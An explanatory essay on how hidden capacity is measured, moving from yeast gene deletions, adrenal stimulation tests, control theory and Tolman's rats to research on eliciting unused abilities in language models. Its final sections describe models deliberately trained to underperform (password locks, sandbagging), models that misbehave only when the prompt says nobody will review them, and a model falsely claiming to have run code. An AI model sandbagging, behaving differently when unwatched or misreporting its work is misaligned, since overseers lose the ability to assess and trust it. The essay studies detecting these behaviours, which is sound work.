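Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and by 2002 a group of laboratories had built a collection of strains that each lack one of them. *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) reports that 18.7% of the genes are essential for growth. Of the strains that survived, 15% grew slowly in rich medium, a broth that contains everything yeast needs. Losing any one of the remaining genes, about 69% of the total, made no obvious difference.

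For most of these genes, rich medium is a quiet environment. Food is plentiful and nothing is poisonous, so a gene that protects the cell against hunger or poison is not needed. To find such genes, researchers mix all the strains together and grow them under some stress. Each strain carries a unique short DNA barcode, and the researchers count the barcodes before and after. The method can pick up small effects because they accumulate. If a strain divides 5% less often than the others, it doubles only 19 times while they double 20 times, and its share of the mixture halves.

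In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues used this method to test the strains under more than a thousand chemical and environmental conditions. According to *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering*, they concluded that yeast needs 97% of its genes for optimal growth in at least one condition. Fission yeast, a distant relative, gave a similar result. *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* reports effects for 3,492 of the 3,509 deletions tested in 131 conditions.

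Rich medium can still place heavy demands on some parts of the cell. Yeast normally lives with either one or two copies of each gene. When researchers removed one copy from yeast with two, growth in rich medium slowed for about 3% of genes. More than half of these genes were connected with ribosomes, the machinery that makes proteins. Many of the effects disappeared in a poorer medium, where every strain grows more slowly. The likely reason, Giaever and Nislow report, is that fast growth in rich medium takes protein production close to its limit.

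### How much a growth effect proves

The more conditions a gene is tested in, the more likely it is to show an effect in at least one of them by chance. If a useless gene has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false effect in any one test, it has a 63% chance of showing at least one in 1,000 tests. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combined 14,495 sets of measurements from 531 studies and found that virtually every gene had at least one strong effect, defined as more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a useless gene would pass that threshold by chance about 0.27% of the time, or over 20 times in 8,000 tests. The finding therefore doesn't prove much by itself.

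How often a gene has an effect is more informative. The median gene had a strong effect in 0.6% of the tests, roughly twice what chance would give, and the genes with the most frequent effects had them in up to 31%. But the tenth of genes with the least frequent effects stayed below 0.3%, which chance could explain. Repeated experiments provide a better check. Turco and colleagues compared eight searches for genes that yeast needs to grow on glycerol. On average, 71% of the strains that failed in one search also failed in at least five of the eight. *Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection* took another approach, scattering the expected number of false effects randomly among the genes 1,000 times to see how many genes would then appear to matter.

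The median also shows how easily a laboratory could miss a gene's function. If a gene matters in 0.6% of conditions, a laboratory that tries 100 conditions at random has a 55% chance of seeing no effect.

Even a real growth effect doesn't show that a gene helps to regulate anything. Cutting a heater's fuel pipe makes a house cold, but the pipe doesn't sense the temperature or respond to it. Turco and colleagues found that yeast strains that can't make the nutrient tryptophan, or the substance yeast makes it from, were sensitive to 1,138 different compounds. They propose that these compounds disrupt the uptake or use of tryptophan, so a cell that can't make its own runs short. If so, the ability to make tryptophan is a spare capacity that matters only when the outside supply fails. But the growth data don't show whether a cell with this ability makes more tryptophan when it runs short, which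 would be regulation, or makes the same amount all the time, which would protect it without regulation. To find out, someone would have to interrupt the outside supply and measure whether production rises.

The case for regulation is stronger when the missing part has a function that would counter the disturbance. In *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function*, Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues (2010) studied protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that work as a unit. In rich medium, 68 of 312 complexes were essential. Under particular stresses, up to 36 others became important for growth. With cisplatin, a drug that damages DNA, these included several complexes that repair DNA. Cells without those complexes probably grew poorly because they were less able to counter the damage.

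Giaever and Nislow report little correlation between the genes a cell switches on under stress and the genes it needs, though biologists used to assume they were the same. When yeast forms spores, for example, only 16% of the genes whose activity changes affect spore production. Observing which genes a cell switches on is therefore a poor substitute for deleting genes to find out which ones it needs.

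The absence of an effect also doesn't show that a gene has no function, because a second gene may do the same job. In Turco and colleagues' data, genes with many effects had 2.9 times the odds of lacking a close copy elsewhere in the genome. Even deletions that don't slow growth can measurably change the cell's metabolism.

### Giving a gland something to do

The adrenal glands release the hormone cortisol, and the body needs much more of it in a serious illness than at rest. The pituitary gland controls this release with another hormone, ACTH. People whose adrenal glands are failing may have vague symptoms for months. Doctors often recognize the problem only after an adrenal crisis, a dangerous lack of cortisol, according to *Evaluation of plasma ACTH in the metyrapone test is insufficient*.

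A blood sample taken at rest identifies only the clearest cases of adrenal insufficiency. Suppose two patients both have a morning cortisol of 12 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL). After a doctor injects each of them with synthetic ACTH, one patient's cortisol rises to 25 and the other's to only 13. Their adrenal glands differ greatly in how much cortisol they can produce, even though the resting samples were the same. *Pediatric Adrenal Insufficiency* describes the standard version of this test, in which the dose is 250 µg and a healthy gland should bring cortisol to at least 18 µg/dL within an hour. A newer version uses only 1 µg.

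Doctors judge a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. *Adrenal Insufficiency*, a review about patients with HIV, gives these figures for resting cortisol, and *Adrenal suppression*, a guide to a side effect of inhaled steroids, gives them for the low-dose test:

| Sign of a failing gland | Detected, out of 100 ill people | Wrongly flagged, out of 100 healthy people |
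|---|---|---|
| Resting cortisol below 5 µg/dL | 36 | Almost none |
| Resting cortisol below 10 µg/dL | 62 | 23 |
| Peak below about 18 µg/dL after 1 µg of ACTH | About 90 | About 10 |

The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of patients, but the stimulation test has a large advantage. Without it, a doctor can detect more ill people only by raising the threshold, which also flags more healthy people as ill.

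A failed test can be misleading when the condition is rare. Mongioì, Condorelli and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Low-Dose ACTH Stimulation Test for Adrenal Insufficiency Diagnosis*, studied the test because they were seeing many false alarms in practice. Of the 103 patients in their study, only four had adrenal insufficiency. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the test would be expected to flag 3.6 of the four ill patients and 9.9 of the 99 healthy ones, so only about 27% of the people who failed would be ill. Birtolo, Antonini and colleagues (2023), in *ACTH Stimulation Test for the Diagnosis of Secondary Adrenal Insufficiency*, point out that patients with the condition may need hormone treatment to survive, but that a lifetime of unnecessary steroids can be harmful.

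The stimulation test can also miss a failure elsewhere in the system, because the injection replaces the ACTH that the pituitary normally releases. If surgery has just damaged a patient's pituitary, the adrenal glands may respond well to the injection even though they will get no such signal in an emergency. The patient reliably fails the test only after the adrenal glands have wasted away from a long time without ACTH.

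The size of the dose also affects the result. The standard injection delivers more ACTH than the body ever produces, so a weakened gland may still pass the test. Doctors tried 1 µg for this reason, and many now consider the small dose better for children, but others see no clear evidence that it is. Small doses are also easier to get wrong. *Pediatric Adrenal Insufficiency* warns that staff can dilute the ACTH incorrectly or lose some of it in long plastic tubing. A healthy gland then looks weak because it received too little ACTH.

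Doctors can test the whole chain with insulin, which lowers blood sugar until the brain triggers the release of cortisol. This was once the best test available, but doctors no longer use it in children because low blood sugar can injure the brain. The accuracy of all these tests is also hard to measure, because researchers need an independent way to know who is ill. In the hospital data behind *Assay-Specific Diagnostic Thresholds for Adrenal Insufficiency*, specialists based the diagnosis partly on peak cortisol in the stimulation test, so the test was bound to agree with the diagnosis to some extent.

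### Finding out what a person is controlling

Doctors who test an adrenal gland already know what it regulates, but people studying behaviour often don't know which variable is being controlled. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, held that people act to keep their perceptions the way they want them. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone in a shower who turns the handle as much as needed to keep the water at the right temperature. An observer who saw only the hand on the handle might not guess that the person was controlling the temperature.

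*To Mix or Not To Mix* explains Powers's remedy, the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses what the person is controlling, disturbs it, and watches whether the person removes the effect. If the person doesn't, the experimenter makes another guess.

A tracking task shows how this works. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, a participant uses a joystick to keep a green bar between two red marks that move unpredictably up and down a screen. A natural guess is that the participant is controlling the gap between the bar and the marks. Each movement of the marks disturbs that gap. To see whether the participant is really countering the disturbance, the experimenter needs to know how much the gap would vary if the hand and the marks moved independently:

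expected variance of the gap = variance of the marks + variance of the bar

Suppose the marks and the bar each typically stray 100 pixels from the middle of the screen. If they moved independently, the variance of the gap between them would be 100² + 100², or 20,000. If the gap typically strays by only 10 pixels, its variance is 100, which is 200 times smaller, so the participant's hand must be cancelling nearly all of the marks' movement.

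The same comparison can rule out wrong guesses about what a participant is controlling. If a participant ignored the marks and held the bar in the middle of the screen, the marks would contribute a variance of 10,000 to the gap and the bar would contribute none. The gap would vary exactly as much as expected without control, so the experimenter would reject the idea that the participant was controlling it. The experimenter could then move the bar directly to test whether the participant was controlling its position.

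A small gap doesn't prove that the participant is keeping it small, because friction or a second person can also steady a variable. The experimenter can check by covering the participant's eyes. If the gap stays small, something else is steadying it. It is also hard to tell which of two variables the participant is controlling when they always change together, such as the gap in pixels and the gap's apparent size. Moving the screen closer would separate them by changing the apparent size but not the number of pixels.

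As with the crane, a successful test gives only a lower bound on range. The tracking program had five settings for how smoothly the marks moved, but to find the participant's limit, the experimenter would have to make the movements steadily faster or larger until the gap widened. Models of this kind can still capture stable differences between people. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* describes a "control profile" that reliably distinguishes individuals, at least in simple movements.

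The test requires a disturbance that lasts long enough for the system to counter it. When a doctor's hammer triggers a knee jerk, the tap stretches a thigh muscle but is over before the leg kicks, so the kick can't undo that stretch. *Living Control Systems* presents the knee jerk as an example of control because the muscle resists the stretch by contracting. This is a plausible account of what the reflex is for, but a steady pull on the muscle would be a fairer test.

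If the gap varies as much as expected, the experimenter still can't conclude that the participant is unable to control it, because the participant may have been bored.

### Rats with no reason to hurry

In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which some rats lacked a motive to reach the end of a maze. They put hungry rats into the maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onward.

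The rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never got any continued to make many. The third group behaved much like the unfed rats until day 11, but their errors fell sharply on day 12, as the textbook figure Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that they did as well that day as the rats that had always got food.

The timing makes the experiment convincing. Rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so they had only one rewarded run before day 12. The always-fed rats had needed many rewarded runs to reach the same level. One run could hardly have taught the third group the whole maze, so they must have learned most of it earlier. The rats that never got food showed no similar improvement around day 11, which rules out some other change that made rats in general improve.

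Tolman and Honzik began rewarding the rats with food on day 11, which gave them a reason to use what they had already learned about the maze. The maze itself was no harder on day 12 than on day 11. In the example of the two heaters, this corresponds to turning on the thermostat rather than waiting for a frost.

Their result fit poorly with the dominant view in psychology at the time. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes this view, which held that learning gradually strengthens the connection between a stimulus and a response. Many psychologists thought that reward strengthened this connection. Ormrod (2008) concludes that reward may matter less for learning than they supposed.

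*Tell me why* suggests that even the unfed rats got a small reward. They were hungry and alone in the maze until someone took them out, so getting out may have been rewarding in itself, which would explain why they improved a little. This is a good objection to the claim that rats learn without any reward. But the rats' performance before day 11 still didn't measure what they knew, because they had learned the maze, with or without a reward, and were not yet showing it.

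The third group also went on to do better than the always-fed rats. Ormrod infers that the third group had learned as much, but if errors measured only knowledge, it must have learned more, despite spending the same number of days in the maze with less reason to pay attention. Perhaps ten days of wandering taught these rats more about the dead ends, or perhaps food is more exciting to a rat that has stopped expecting it. In either case, even the always-fed group's record may not have shown the best it could do. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the rats' running times, which measure knowledge less directly than errors do, because a rat can hurry without knowing the maze any better but has to know where a dead end is to avoid it.

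Psychologists also argued about what the rats had learned. *Place vs. Response Learning* lists possibilities that Tolman's group considered, such as a habit of turning right at a certain point or a sense of where the food was in the room. Tolman favoured the idea that rats form a "cognitive map". In his later sunburst maze, experimenters blocked the rats' usual roundabout route and offered many paths fanning out in different directions, to see whether the rats would take the one towards the food. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the attempts to repeat this experiment and found that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence of shortcutting. Their finding weakens the case for maps but not the 1930 result, because a rat that had only learned which turns lead nowhere could also have improved overnight.

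The experiment worked because hungry rats want food. If Tolman and Honzik had offered something the rats didn't care about, the third group would have kept wandering, and observers could easily have concluded that these rats had learned nothing.

### Capacity that fades

Physical fitness is less durable than the rats' knowledge of the maze, which they still had when they needed it. In 1966, five 20-year-old men in Dallas spent three weeks in bed and then trained hard for eight weeks, while researchers tracked their maximal oxygen uptake, the most oxygen the body can use per minute in all-out exercise. The researchers tested the same men again at 50 and, as *A forty-year follow-up of the Dallas Bed Rest and Training Study* describes, at 60. The physiologist Joyner points out that three weeks in bed had reduced their uptake more than 30 years of ageing did. According to *A re-analysis of the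 1968 Saltin et al. bedrest paper*, the original researchers attributed the drop after bed rest to the heart, which could no longer pump as much blood at full effort.

Five men are too few for a precise estimate, but later studies also found a large loss. In *Running vs. resistance exercise to counteract deconditioning induced by 90-day head-down bedrest*, maximal oxygen uptake fell by 21% in the first month and by a total of 26% after three. The decline clearly slowed, since at the first month's pace the volunteers would have lost 63% by the end. Other studies found first-month losses of 24% to 27%. The evidence is weaker for older people. *Cardiorespiratory Fitness Decline After Short-Term Experimental Bed Rest in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, found consistent declines after one or two weeks but could not estimate how large a decline to expect.

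A person at rest may show little sign of lost capacity. In *Cardiopulmonary deconditioning and plasma volume loss are not sufficient*, the peak oxygen uptake of volunteers who did nothing to counteract the effects of bed rest fell 24%, from 35.6 to 27.2 millilitres per minute per kilogram of body weight. Their blood pressure while lying down rose from 129/77 to 135/86. A doctor who saw only the second blood pressure reading could not have told from it that the patient had lost about a quarter of their capacity.

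An old test result is therefore likely to be too high for someone who has been inactive since, and the error may be largest for the people who scored highest. *Effects of 3-day bed rest on physiological responses to graded exercise* reports that three days in bed lowered peak oxygen uptake by 17% in endurance athletes, but by only 10% in strength athletes and sedentary men. If an endurance athlete scored 60 before the bed rest and a sedentary man scored 40, they would score about 50 and 36 afterward. The old results would still rank them correctly, but would overstate the athlete's capacity by 20% and the sedentary man's by 11%. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues among highly trained athletes, since *Effects of Bed Rest on Physical Performance in Athletes* found no bed-rest studies of their performance.

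Old results can also be too low, because training can raise capacity after a test. *The Dallas Bed Rest and Training Study* (2019) reports that training raised the men's maximal oxygen uptake by 33%, compared with 10% to 15% in earlier studies of sedentary young men. The researchers attributed the difference to the men's low starting point and an extremely strenuous programme. On their last day in bed, the men could not have matched their earlier results however hard they tried, although they could regain that capacity with training.

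## Experiments that draw out unused abilities of AI models

How well a language model does a task depends heavily on how people ask. When Song and colleagues deleted a single instruction from their agents' prompt, the agents lost most of their influence in two simple games. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its best performance at a task. Anyone who tests models for dangerous skills relies on it, because a model that fails a badly posed test may pass a better one. But some elicitation methods go too far because they train the model and, as with the Dallas volunteers, results after training do not measure what was possible before it.

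### From a better prompt to new training

A tester who wants to know whether a model can solve a hard competition math problem can start by asking for the answer. If the answer is wrong, the easiest remedy is a better prompt, such as one that asks the model to work through the problem before answering. The tester can also put a few solved problems into the prompt (few-shot prompting), or write the first words of the answer and let the model continue (prefilling). Another option is to allow more computation per answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Software called a scaffold can also connect the model to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and run it in a loop.

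Unlike all of this, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sorts the common elicitation methods into two groups: prompting with scaffolding, and fine-tuning for the particular skill. Testers often prompt a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. Developers can use one such model to test many skills, whereas fine-tuning requires a new round of training for each skill.

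A harder task places a heavier demand on a model, as a colder night does on a heater. The analogy is only partial, because someone testing a heater changes only the weather, while an experiment on a model can also change its prompt, tools or training. A better prompt can be more like switching on the thermostat, or like the food that Tolman and Honzik put at the end of the maze, in that it draws out an ability the model already has. A tool or a long training run can be more like fitting a larger heating element, which adds capacity.

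*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves that extra computation can only make use of the information and actions a system already has, while new evidence or tools can change what is possible for it. Suppose that two coins lie on a table, and a system has to say whether they match but can see only one of them. If the hidden coin is equally likely to show either side, the system will be right half the time however long it reasons, because a matching pair and a mismatched pair look the same to it. A camera pointed at the hidden coin removes this limit. So if a model does better with more time to reason, it already had the information and actions it needed to improve, but if it does better with a search engine, the search engine may have supplied information it lacked.

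Liu shows that a system with more information can do worse than its predecessor on the same budget if carrying out the policies that worked before now uses more of that budget.

Testers also need a rule about prompts to decide what counts as an unused ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative range of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, someone testing a model's French vocabulary may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. They point out that it is hard to show that a model does not possess a capability, since nobody can try every prompt.

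### Models with a skill that testers know is there

If elicitation finds no hidden ability, either the model has none or the method missed it. To measure how good a method is, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, and compared the result with what the model could do when given it.

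With supervised fine-tuning, a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter contains much less information than a page of working. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the other areas, often even when each area had its own password.

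The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When trained on solutions from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed well below its own hidden level, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a 2024 safety test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. This kind of fine-tuning may reveal only part of a model's hidden skill if that skill exceeds that of anyone who could write the examples.

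Testers who can recognize good solutions but can't write them can still use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, which left hardly any correct solutions to reward. It recovered nothing when the lock made the model produce random tokens.

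Abilities hidden by an artificial lock may be easier to bring out than those that go unused naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues added their locks at the end of training. When they trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. They also suspect that a skill that nobody deliberately trained and hid may be less prominent in a model, and so harder to bring out.

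Newer experiments show that the best method depends on how the skill was hidden. *The Elicitation Game* (Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reused its models. Some have password locks. Others are "circuit-broken", meaning that training disrupted their internal activity on the task instead of teaching them to imitate a weak model. Each kind comes in a base version and an instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly after each kind of elicitation.

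| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, the main kind in the study. A tester who relied on examples in the prompt would have concluded that the circuit-broken base model knew almost nothing, though two other methods raised its score to around 60%. A tester who relied on fine-tuning would have badly underrated both locked models. The fine-tuning result seems to contradict the results from 2024, but multiple-choice questions were the hard case for fine-tuning then too, and a small set of examples may not have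 been enough.

The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which targets attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in the text. They looked for the heads whose links to related heads weakened most when the model was underperforming, and trained a small adjustment to those heads alone. The method was the most consistent in the table, but the best on only two of the four models.

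Other tests used models whose prompts told them to answer wrongly. Five correct examples raised one model's score from 27% to 73% but lowered another's from 24% to 16%. Each method gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so testers should try several and keep the highest score. A model might underperform on purpose without being told to, and a method's success against restrictions that researchers added is weak evidence that it would work in that case.

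### What ordinary models leave out

Nobody has a password that unlocks an ordinary model's unused abilities, so researchers can only compare what it does by default with what it does on request. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 150 short stories and 150 pieces of practical advice, each about a problem such as a missed deadline or a quarrel. None of the 300 responses solved the problem through divine intervention, an obstacle vanishing for no reason, or anything else without an ordinary cause. The rule of 3 ÷ n gives an upper bound of about 1% on how often such solutions occur. When explicitly asked for examples of them in 90 separate trials, the models gave them 80% to 87% of the time.

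The study has several weaknesses, most of which Shigemura acknowledges. One person judged every response and counted a doubtful case as ordinary if the story's own logic could explain it. The models ran on public websites, where companies can change them without notice. Shigemura had not planned the 90 trials in advance and meant them only as a check that the models had the ability.

The comparison is also between two different tasks, listing examples of miraculous rescues and writing a story that ends with one. A story that ends in an unexplained coincidence is usually worse, so the zeros probably reflect a lack of demand or motive rather than of ability. The figures of 80% to 87% don't measure ability well either, since a model that has read a great deal of mythology could very likely have named a divine intervention in the remaining trials. The study does show that people can't infer a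 model's repertoire from its ordinary output, even from 300 samples.

Weak elicitation is common in published research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models in areas such as medicine, law and education. It compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The typical paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

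The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps the estimated dates are too late, or perhaps researchers who report dates tend to use newer models.

Readers often can't tell how hard researchers tried to draw out a model's abilities. Many recent models have a setting that lets them reason at length before answering, but only 21% of the full papers on such models reported whether it was on or off. If nine settings each independently reduced a model's performance by 5%, the model would keep 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its performance. With reductions of 10%, it would keep 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that real settings aren't independent, because a good choice in one can make up for a poor choice in another.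 Despite these possible losses, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

A paper's conclusion can still be true even if the model it tested was behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the evaluations, so they can't say how many of the reported failures would disappear with a newer model or better elicitation. A reader who sees the claim "AI fails at diagnosis" should treat it as a result about one model in one configuration.

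### When training reveals an ability and when it creates one

When a locked model improves after fine-tuning, researchers know it already had the skill because they hid it. With an ordinary model, they have to work out whether the training revealed a skill or added one. The difference matters for safety because someone with little money and few examples may be able to bring out a dangerous skill that the model already has.

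People often assume that supervised fine-tuning only copies while reinforcement learning discovers. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the method doesn't settle the matter. Supervised examples can come from a stronger model and carry skills that the trained model never had. Reinforcement learning, on the other hand, usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. For the best trade-off between reward and penalty, they derive a relation that amounts to

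new odds of a right answer = old odds × e^(extra reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. The odds are then multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right 1 time in 1,000 becomes right 96% of the time, which looks like a new skill even though the training has only reweighted answers the model already gave. A model that was right 1 time in a billion still almost never succeeds, and a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

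Language models give nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly they can produce almost anything. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce with limited tries and search. They say that training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour already possible within those limits more frequent, and creates one if it makes new behaviour possible within them. Some behaviour is hard to classify because it depends on a long chain of unlikely steps. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps may get a model through such a chain when ordinary sampling would not.

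Researchers can apply this definition by giving the original model many tries at each problem. If its chance of success on one try is p, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per try | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% |

Many results of this kind suggest that reinforcement learning mostly reveals abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong in its default mode before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved every one of them within 64 tries. However, it already solved them on 23.5% of single tries, so they were never far out of reach. Much of the improvement from a short training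 run came from putting answers in the required format. In a much longer run, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30% to 41%, which the paper treats as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find out which words account for a model's improvement after reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, this training had raised a small model's success rate on one try from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", so they made the original model begin with the same word and then continue on its own. This raised the original model's success rate to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the one from training. The word contains no mathematics, so the original model must already have had the ability behind this part of the improvement.

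Zhang and colleagues then ran both models side by side. Wherever the two preferred different next tokens, which happened about 4% of the time, they used the trained model's choice, and the original model wrote everything else. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. A few choices can matter a great deal, so this result doesn't show that the original model already had nearly all of the skill. A weak chess player who could get a grandmaster's move whenever the two disagreed would also play much better. When the researchers used the original model's own first choice at these points instead, it reached only 14.7%, so the trained model contributed more than a willingness to commit to a first choice.

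*KARL* (2026), which reports on agents trained with reinforcement learning for knowledge tasks, offers evidence on the other side. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two tries was higher than the original model's best score in sixteen. This is a large improvement, but sixteen is a small number of tries for showing that an ability was absent. As the table shows, a solution with a 1% chance per try turns up in only 15% of sets of sixteen, so the original model might have caught up if given a few hundred tries.

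Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make a stronger case that training can create new abilities, because they allowed 256 tries. They also explain why ordinary reinforcement learning tends to stall. A common method has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, as happens on the hardest problems, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

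To remedy this, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 tries, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models. The share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. By Li and Liu's definition, the guided training created some ability, at least when a model gets 256 tries, though it might not have if the model got a million.

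### Measuring what the model had to learn

A different criterion is how much information the model has to take in. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. Each training example has a right answer, and the model's surprise at it is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. They add up the surprise as the model sees each example for the first time, then subtract the fully trained model's surprise at the same number of new examples:

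excess description length = total surprise during first pass − number of examples × final average surprise

Two models might both start with a surprise of 4 bits per example and end at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. One drops to 1 bit after the first example, so its total excess is 3 bits. It probably only needed to learn which of its skills to use. The other improves evenly over the whole run, so its excess averages 1.5 bits per example, or about 1,500 bits in total. The second model absorbed 500 times as much as the first, even though their scores before and after training are identical.

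In experiments that support this idea, the companion study *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the model already has the skill. Teaching a skill to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead of bits. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Because so few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, the models must already have had most of what they needed.

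The most convincing test changes what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that after a model was taught a skill such as multiplication in one form, it no longer had to learn a related task, and the ability only needed eliciting. The information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers, the measure fell to almost zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn.

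The measure depends on the training method, so a clumsy method can make an existing skill look new. It covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning. Learning the required answer format also takes bits, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A small number of bits doesn't always mean that the whole skill was present. For example, a model that can already shift letters along the alphabet may need only one example of a simple cipher to decode messages it has never seen. We could say that the example revealed the ability to decode or that it completed that ability, and the difference seems to be one of description.

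The two criteria can also conflict. Cai and colleagues gave each model only about 60 worked solutions in total, which is little information if only the teaching is counted, yet the models then solved problems that they hadn't solved in 256 tries. The reinforcement learning that followed the worked solutions may explain most of this improvement, and the bit-counting method can't yet measure its contribution. Reporting the number of tries, the examples and the amount of training is therefore more useful than declaring that an ability was or wasn't there.

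Ease of learning can also help testers find hidden behaviour if they have a control model for comparison. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five models that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour, and the researchers could not tell the models from their controls using any of ten prompting tricks. They then trained all the models, including the controls, on blatant examples of the behaviour but allowed only 5% of the parameters to change. After this training, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its control in every pair.

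This comparison works only with the right amount of training. Training too few parameters teaches neither model anything, while training all of them may teach both models the behaviour fully and hide the difference between them. A tester who fine-tunes as hard as possible may therefore produce a behaviour without finding out whether the model already had it.

Kane and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Researchers had found prompts that made it falsely say that it had run some code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters of an add-on to the model, the false reports about code reached 64% of their level under full fine-tuning, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. These experiments concern tendencies rather than skills, since any of the models could have produced the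 behaviour. Nobody has established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### The best try and the dependable one

Elicitation aims for a model's best performance, so it can lead testers to overrate what the model will do in normal use. In the 256-try test, for example, a program that guessed at random would get about 23% of the problems right at least once, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. A right answer in such a test might come from sound reasoning or a lucky guess, and researchers have to read the working to know which.

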